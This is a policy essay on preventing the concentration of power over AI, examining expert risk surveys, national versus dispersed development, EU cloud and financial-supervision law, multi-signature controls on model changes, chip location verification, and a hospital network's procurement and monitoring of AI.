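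For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if current practices continued and if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

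| Risk | Current practices continue | Practical measures taken |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity, just below the highest score of 3.49. Of the experts, 23.5 per cent put it among their top three concerns, second only to the 26.8 per cent who included weapons and cyberattacks.

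The survey's definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss alone could count as a catastrophe, so the 18 per cent is not the probability of a coup. The margin of error runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, which makes the order of the risks in the table uncertain. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

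The experts did not consider either concentration or misuse minor enough to accept in order to solve the other. They expected practical measures to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Some explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards do little to change. The experts also gave the providers of computing, cloud services and data comparatively little responsibility for reducing the risks. That seems a mistake for power centralisation, since so few companies supply the chips and cloud services.

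### Can one holder act alone?

A simple calculation shows why both sides of this debate can be right. Suppose n organisations hold a powerful model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. If any one of them can cause the disaster alone, the risk is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Now suppose the danger is an abuse that requires every holder's consent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing. The risk is then

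0.01ⁿ.

| Holders | Any one can cause a disaster | All must consent to an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 100 | 63% | Practically zero |

Releasing a dangerous virus or attacking a power grid belongs in the middle column, so the risk rises with the number of holders. Changing what all of a country's AI systems tell people belongs in the last column if every supplier would have to cooperate.

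The low probabilities in the last column are correct only if the holders decide independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes them all agree, such as a war or an order from a government they all answer to. The risk of joint abuse then never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many holders there are. Ten American laboratories all answer to the American government, so they are a weaker check on it than ten independent holders would be.

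A coup fits neither column neatly, because one holder can attempt it and the others can resist. Suppose a sole holder has a 1 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and 90 per cent of such attempts would succeed. The risk of a successful seizure is

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 per cent.

With ten holders, the chance that at least one tries rises to 9.6 per cent. Dispersal then makes a successful seizure less likely only if fewer than about 9 per cent of attempts succeed, since 0.9 ÷ 9.6 = 0.094. With three holders, the chance of an attempt is 3 per cent, and the success rate must be below about 30 per cent. These figures assume that each holder remains as likely to try as before, but rivals able to defeat a coup would probably also deter some attempts, which favours dispersal.

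Rivals' ability to resist a seizure of power depends on how good their models are. A thousand owners of year-old models could do little to stop a laboratory with a much stronger one, though each could still misuse their own. A few institutions close to the frontier, under different political control, would do more to prevent a coup than a great many far behind it.

The number of copies of a model can differ from the number of parties who must approve its use. Five institutions could share one copy in one data centre, so that thieves have only one building to attack, and require all five to approve any dangerous use. But the institution that guards the building might seize the machines and ignore the other four. If each institution keeps its own copy, none can shut the others out, but any one of them can misuse the model or lose it to thieves. An alliance that trains a model to protect its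 members from being cut off from AI faces the same choice between sharing one copy and keeping several.

### Should there be a single project?

Some people want a single organisation to build the most powerful AI. Drago and Laine note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches people across most work. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the American government would end up running such a project and that laboratories needed far better protection against spies.

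A single national project would leave fewer copies of the weights to guard, and scarce chips could go to one effort instead of being split among several. Without domestic competitors, its managers could spend longer on testing, and legislators would have only one organisation to supervise. But the project would still be racing foreign ones, and its leaders could use that race to justify skipping the tests.

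The main objection is that a national project would give the strongest AI to a government that already commands an army and a police force. No independent laboratory would be advanced enough to notice a hidden loyalty in that AI or offer a system that could resist it. Drago and Laine compare the idea to the Marxist-Leninist promise that a temporary dictatorship would wither away. In the Soviet Union, that dictatorship gave Stalin his power. They also cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments tend to keep much of the power they gain in a crisis. The Soviet comparison is harsh, since a project under a working parliament and courts would start with checks that Stalin never faced. But an emergency would strain those checks most, and a government is most likely to create the project during one.

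An international project could end the race between its members and let each of them veto abuses. But they would be slow to agree, and the race would continue if a leading AI power stayed out. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants global control over the training of advanced models, concedes that centralisation might make takeover risks worse. A joint project is safer than a national one only if no member can run the model alone, which the country hosting the data centre will always be tempted to do.

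On balance, a single national project looks like the worst arrangement for preventing a seizure of power, although it may be the best for preventing theft. A government that still wanted such a project would have to divide control of it before the first model was ready, because the people in charge would have little reason to share control afterwards.

### Dispersing the defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an alternative to both the uncontrolled spread of AI and central control over it. He would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, especially those that people can use without trusting a central authority. If hospitals, towns and households are harder to harm, a government has less reason to restrict who may use AI.

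Drago and Laine take this approach. They suggest, for example, that AI could rewrite old, insecure software, companies that make DNA could screen their orders, and towns could monitor wastewater for new diseases. They want several layers of defence because no single layer will be perfect. Like backup providers, the layers help most if they fail independently.

Drago and Laine also see defence against catastrophes caused by AI as a way to prevent concentration, because they expect that such a catastrophe would lead frightened governments to centralise AI.

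Open models can help defenders directly, as one did after the break-in at Hugging Face. But defences have to reach almost everyone, because an attacker needs only one victim whose defences are out of date. Some attacks may also have no affordable defence, and Bostrom's argument for restricting access still applies to those.

The weaknesses in deployed cryptography will be a test of how fast defences can spread. Newer encryption standards already avoid these weaknesses by relying on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If that lag also holds for cryptography, anyone with enough hardware could use open models to look for the same weaknesses from about the middle of 2027, or somewhat later if unreleased models are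 far ahead of released ones. Keeping the strongest models closed for longer would make a hospital safer only if it used the extra time to replace its encryption.

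## Which laws and institutions keep control divided?

Whoever supplies AI may be able to stop it, alter it, watch how people use it or set its price. Laws and institutions can limit these powers, but somebody has to enforce the limits, and whoever does gains some power.

| Instrument | Power it limits | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rules | Charging captive customers more | Regulators who decide which services count |
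| Supervision of critical suppliers | Running an essential service carelessly | Financial regulators |
| Competition and utility rules | Setting unfair prices and terms | Competition authorities and price-setters |
| Public computing and models | All four, for people who can use the public alternative | The body that shares out machines and trains the model |
| Access guarantees | Cutting customers off | Whoever judges the exceptions |
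| Checks inside laboratories | Secretly altering a model | Auditors, and staff whose approval is needed |
| Training licences | Building a dangerous model | The government |
| Chip controls | Using chips in forbidden places or ways | Whoever holds the chips' keys |

### The right to leave

Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers. A contract can require at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, according to the law firm William Fry. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, including for sending customers their own data. Techzine (2025) reported that large cloud companies were already dropping transfer fees when the Act took effect.

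These fees are often a small part of the cost of leaving. Suppose the insurer that would pay $120,000 to switch has 200 terabytes stored with its provider, which charges 5 cents a gigabyte to send it out. The ban saves

200,000 × $0.05 = $10,000.

Spread over 24 months, the extra amount the provider can charge before the insurer has a reason to leave falls from $5,000 a month to about $4,600.

Customers who switch will still have to pay engineers to rebuild their systems, and may also owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* reports that a provider can still pass on the actual cost of copying data to a second cloud used in parallel. The ban therefore helps departing customers more than those who want a permanent backup. According to TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, OVHcloud, a French competitor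 of the American clouds, told customers that proprietary formats and staff trained on one system would still make switching difficult.

The EU Data Act does not mention AI models as a category. Gauci's *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* argues that it probably covers a model that businesses use through an API and pay for by the token, because they are in effect buying computing. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary consumer chatbot. The European Commission has said that a music-streaming service falls outside the rules because its customers want music, not computing. Chatbot users similarly want answers rather than computing.

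Even a business customer gets no right to the weights, so it can't take a fine-tuned version of a closed model to a new provider. The Act's duty to help customers get comparable results from their new provider applies only to basic infrastructure such as rented servers, according to the recital reproduced by DATUREX. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes a broader right to take the context an AI system has built up about a person to a new provider, as people can take a phone number to a new network. For chatbot users, this right would matter far more than a ban on transfer fees.

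Regulators will have considerable influence over how the Act is interpreted. The Dutch competition authority has drafted 52 pages of guidance with a 28-question checklist for contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). But it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand its data. Proposed amendments leave this question open but expressly allow proportionate penalties for early termination (Greenberg Traurig, *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*). If a customer has to pay off most of a three-year contract to leave early, the right to leave is worth little until the contract is nearly over.

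### Supervising the suppliers of banks

A bank cannot inspect Amazon's data centres very thoroughly, and Amazon has little reason to let each of its thousands of customers try. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and Britain's critical third parties regime give the job of inspection to financial regulators.

European supervisors decide which technology suppliers to oversee by collecting financial firms' lists of technology contracts and assessing how many essential functions rely on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers can object before the final decision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025, the supervisors designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information, inspect suppliers, make recommendations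 and in some circumstances impose penalties, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Although the law is meant to keep services running, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of a supplier as a last resort.

In Britain, the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial system, and three regulators oversee them jointly. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* says the regulators can write rules for a single supplier. The Treasury first designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) says the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. Oversight covers only the services the financial system depends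 on, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators supervise the supplier of the machines but not the developer of the model. This gap matters more as banks use more outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53 per cent of financial firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A parliamentary committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI companies (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*). European officials also expect to designate AI companies,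 but in December 2026 they gave no timetable.

Designating a company for European oversight doesn't prevent failures. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 that affected several European financial firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. Both companies had been under European oversight for about a year, which may be too short to judge the results. European regulators can demand better backups, but they can't overrule an order from the US government. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report that some risk managers doubt how much control these regulators have over American parent companies.

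### Working but wrong

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms tend to manage AI under the wrong set of rules. Laws such as the EU's AI Act cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a service survives when something fails. A model can meet every requirement of laws like the AI Act even if the bank using it has no way to operate without it. Firms also often assign the two sets of rules to departments that don't share records.

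British resilience rules require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to a service that they could accept, usually expressed as a length of time. Shelby points out that AI can fail without stopping. If a provider changes its model and credit decisions get worse, every monitor still shows a working service. He wants firms to keep checking for wrong answers and to decide in advance how many count as a failure.

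Shelby also sorts AI systems into four tiers. Tier 1 contains critical systems with no workable substitute, and Tier 2 contains critical systems that the firm could replace or do without for a time. Tiers 3 and 4 divide less critical systems in the same way. A system can change tier even if its software stays the same. For example, a chatbot is in Tier 2 if a contact centre could take over from it, but it moves to Tier 1 if managers cut the centre's staff to save money. He calls a backup that exists only on paper "fictional".

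The paper's examples are invented, and it gives no data on how many firms have this problem. Shelby also admits that it is hard to monitor a model running on someone else's machines, and that no single firm can see how many others depend on the same model. Supervisors can see this, which is the best argument for giving them the power to designate AI developers.

### Competition law and utility duties

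The European Commission is considering whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds are "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. Amazon has 30 per cent of the European cloud market and Microsoft has 25 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Gatekeepers have to make their services work with competitors' and may not favour their own products or lock customers in. If designated, the companies would have six months to comply.

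The Commission sent both companies preliminary findings in June 2026, and people familiar with the case expected a decision in November, but it hadn't come by early December. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that the Act has led to fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google, and that it has angered President Trump and complicated trade talks. The Commission's freedom to restrain American cloud companies may therefore depend partly on what else Europe wants from the US government.

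Competition law has had little effect on the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025. The test in merger law is whether one company gains influence over another, and a cloud company can rent computing power to a developer, own shares in it and resell its models without meeting that test.

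Some scholars want to treat AI more like railways or electricity. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose tools that include requiring companies to treat customers equally and separating the layers of the industry. A common carrier has to serve everyone on the same published terms. That duty would probably have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf over its impending sale to a rival. Separation would prevent a model's maker from selling an app builder that competes with Lovable.

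A common carrier duty doesn't control the price, because a company can overcharge everyone equally. Utility regulators therefore often set the revenue a company may collect:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (permitted return × capital invested).

If regulators let a company earn an 8 per cent return on its data centres, it can make $8 billion in profit on $100 billion of them. Another $10 billion of data centres would add $800 million, even if customers hardly needed them. Regulators also have to forecast costs, which is harder for AI than for a water company because the cost of producing an answer changes so fast.

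Utility status might also make the leading companies harder to displace, because regulators who guarantee a company's return have a reason to protect it from cheaper newcomers. Requiring equal access is more promising than controlling prices while several developers still compete. The rule would need exceptions for dangerous customers and for shortages, and whoever wrote them would decide who gets AI when there isn't enough.

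### Public computing and public models

Governments can also compete with private suppliers. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, so outsiders can look for a hidden bias or loyalty far more easily than in most open-weight models. By the usual estimate, the training took

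6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 13 times as much as went into Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, but about an eightieth of what went into the biggest commercial models of 2025. Repeating the run would cost about $12 million, at $50 an hour for every eight B200 chips and with the chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which are a large part of the real cost.

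The table compares several public budgets with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. It includes CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people who want a shared international AI laboratory often use it as a model.

| Public effort | Budget | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the Apertus training run | About $12 million | 0.02% |
| American National AI Research Resource | $30 million through fiscal 2026 | 0.06% |
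| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | Up to £500 million | A little over 1% |
| CERN | Roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year | About 3% |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories", announced in 2025 | €20 billion over several years | About 45% |

An AI laboratory on CERN's budget could train good models and check other people's, but it couldn't keep pace with the most advanced ones. CERN is more useful as a model for sharing control than as a model for funding. Richer members pay more, yet each member has one vote on the governing council. CERN's members have had less to fight over than an AI laboratory's members would, since particle collisions have little commercial or military value. CERN can also publish its results freely, whereas a laboratory with a dangerous model would have to decide which members could use it.

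Public ownership also creates a point of control, because a committee that allocates computing time can refuse it to critics. A research commons like the one Konwinski proposes would be safer if it had several sources of money and nobody could end a project without giving reasons.

### Guarantees of access

A hospital can ask its provider for a contract with reserved capacity, six months' notice of withdrawal, and compensation if the provider breaks either promise. This helps if the provider wants to save money, but not if a government orders it to withdraw service, because such contracts usually excuse a provider that obeys a government order.

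European law protects cloud customers better against foreign surveillance than against having their service cut off. Gauci notes that the Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. The Act does not similarly guarantee that the service will keep running if a foreign government wants it stopped.

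A treaty could bind the governments themselves, but Europe asked Washington for guaranteed access to chips and models in June 2026 without success. Oil-importing countries created a more reliable kind of guarantee when they founded the International Energy Agency after the Arab embargo of 1973. Members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports and agree to share supplies in a severe shortage. Each member already has oil at home, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the others keeping their word.

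An AI version could require every member to store tested model weights and reserve enough chips to run essential services for 90 days. Unlike oil, weights don't run out, though they become outdated. Members would probably argue over who could declare an emergency and whether a country could withhold its newest model because of a security threat.

### Checks inside laboratories

Customers and foreign governments can't see who changes a model or why, so some checks have to operate inside the developer. In the United States, state laws impose most of these checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in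 annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, but the company decides what to promise. A $1 million fine is also small for a frontier developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, which takes in about $3.4 million an hour. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But auditors may go easy on a company if it can replace them the following year.

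Insiders often know things that auditors miss. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had breached its trust by breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this. One said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case shows why a whistleblower law has to specify whom employees may talk to. California protects reports made to public authorities or within the company, so employees who talk to a private evaluator have less protection.

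A company can also require several people to approve each change to a model or its standing instructions. It can enforce this with digital keys, so that the machines load a new version only if enough keyholders have signed it. If there are n keyholders and a change needs k signatures, the number of people who can block it by refusing is

n − k + 1.

If a change needs signatures from three of five people, three of them have to collude to slip one in, and any three can block one by refusing to sign. Requiring all five would make collusion harder, but one stubborn or absent person could then stop an urgent safety fix.

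The keyholders also shouldn't all work for the same boss. A chief executive who can fire all five can probably get all five signatures, so one or two keys could go to an outside auditor or a director whom the executive can't dismiss. And the system has to be hard to bypass. After Grok's "white genocide" answers in May 2025, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for changes to the chatbot's prompt.

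### The power to block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger controls, though he opposes a general pause. He wants frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory with a much more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

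David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. If complying with the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $30 billion early in 2026, but almost half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million.

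Sacks's charge is therefore plausible for the tests and assessments, unless the law exempts small companies as New York's does. It fits the waiting period less well, because a small company without a frontier model would not have to wait, while Anthropic would lose up to three months in each generation to any foreign laboratory outside the law. Anthropic could still benefit if the rules made customers trust its models more. Whether the rules would reduce the danger is a separate question from whether Amodei's company would profit.

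The government could also abuse the power to block training. An administration that disliked a laboratory's politics, or wanted it to drop its limits on military use, could delay its licence without saying why. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that such pressure is plausible. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the permitted grounds for a block, giving the decision to a commission whose members the president can't easily remove, and making every block expire after 30 days unless a court extends it. Judges would then need technical advisers who don't work for the laboratories, and few such advisers exist.

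### Chips that report where they are

A government can enforce a limit on training only if it knows where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips.

One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than

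round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is within 800 kilometres of that server. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. But a slow connection can make an honest owner look suspicious, and a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could answer from a different machine in Singapore.

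Location reports tell a government where a chip is but don't stop it from running. Under other proposals, a chip would shut down or slow down unless it regularly received a new signed licence. Several governments could use this to enforce an agreement to limit training. It would also let whoever signed the licences shut down or slow every data centre with those chips, including those serving hospitals. A thief who stole the signing key, or a fault in the licensing server, could stop machines belonging to hundreds of unconnected owners.

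Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. Days earlier, Chinese officials had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in one of its chips. Suspicion alone may push buyers towards domestic suppliers, which would weaken the control that a kill switch is meant to provide.

Governments could get much of the benefit with less danger by requiring chips to report their approximate location to an agency run by several countries, without building in a way to turn them off. A licensing system would be harder to abuse if several countries had to sign each refusal and chips kept working whenever the countries disagreed. The United States would have to give up some control to make this credible, and it has shown little interest in that so far.

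### Bounded decentralisation

Each of these instruments takes power from one place and creates some in another. A theory of divided government has to explain how the new powers can check one another.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay by Alex Chalmers, examines the anarchist idea of moving authority from large institutions to self-governing communities. Applied to AI, this idea leads to proposals for small models owned by the people they affect. Chalmers objects that nobody can say which community should decide, that activists and professionals tend to dominate community meetings, and that somebody still has to pay for the computers and settle disputes between communities.

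One liberal tradition holds that no institution, whether a state, a company or a community, should have complete authority over any part of life. The American constitution divided power so that officials would have reasons to resist each other. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries. The rules lasted where users helped to govern the resource, noticed violations while working, and had more than one way to enforce the rules.

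Ostrom also found that successful systems were often nested. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers' associations share out each canal's water, and a tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. Chalmers would let doctors' organisations, insurers and buyers set conditions for AI in their own fields, while states handle matters such as the security of frontier model weights. Belshaw calls this arrangement "bounded decentralisation" in *The concentration of power in AI labs*.

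A surgeon's refusal to use a model may influence how its developer designs the next one, but it doesn't give anyone else the means to train a model. Chalmers concedes that such refusals leave frontier development concentrated in as few laboratories as before.

### A hospital network buys AI

Suppose a public network of twelve EU hospitals wants AI for three jobs. Each system falls into one of Shelby's tiers according to what the staff could do without it.

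| Task | What happens if the AI stops | Tier | Who may switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging urgent scans, with radiologists on call | Radiologists read every scan | 2 | Each hospital's head of radiology |
| Flagging urgent scans, with nobody on call | Urgent cases wait until morning | 1 | Each hospital's head of radiology, once cover is arranged |
| Ranking the waiting list for surgery | Surgeons return to a points system | 2 | Each hospital's medical board |
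| Drafting letters to patients | Doctors write them | 4 | Any doctor |

The network buys for all twelve hospitals because together they get better terms than one would alone. It can require every bidder to show how the hospitals could switch to another provider, which public buyers increasingly do, according to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026). A public hospital district has the same switching rights under the Data Act as a private company. DORA covers finance, not hospitals, so the network has to write its own inspection rights into the contract.

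Now suppose the provider changes the model that reads scans without announcing it, and the error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Each month the network checks 400 scans whose correct diagnosis is known. It normally expects about 20 errors and raises an alarm at 32. At the higher rate it would find about 40 errors on average, and the check would detect the change in roughly nine months out of ten. If the error rate had not changed, the check would raise a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time. A single hospital would have only about 33 of those scans, with one or two errors in a normal month and three or four after the change, which is too small a difference to notice.

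Monitoring works better across the network, but each hospital should keep the power to stop the AI system, because its doctors can see when a particular patient is in danger. If only the network could stop it, a manager worried about costs might wait too long. If the twelve hospitals each chose their own model, though, they would need twelve sets of tests, and each would have much less evidence.

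A harder case is when the network's managers misuse the AI themselves, for instance by telling it to rank patients who are expensive to treat lower on the waiting list. Marciniak thinks private control of a service is most dangerous when people need the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how it decides and can't get a decision reviewed. These conditions can also hold in a public network, where patients need surgery and usually can't go elsewhere. The network should therefore publish the ranking rules, require a medical board to approve changes to them, and let patients appeal to someone outside the network.

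A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay objects that professionals may call a technology unsafe when they mean it threatens their jobs. Radiologists with the power to ban scan-reading AI permanently, for example, might do so even if it saved lives. The network could let a hospital stop a system immediately, but require it to publish its reasons and have outside doctors review the evidence within 30 days. Patients' representatives should join the review, because patients are harmed both by bad AI and by the refusal of good AI.

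Bounded decentralisation handles these disputes fairly well because somebody nearby has both the knowledge and the authority to act. It helps much less if a foreign government orders the provider to stop. The doctors, the medical boards and the network will lose the model even if they all object, so the scans need a fallback that doesn't depend on the provider.
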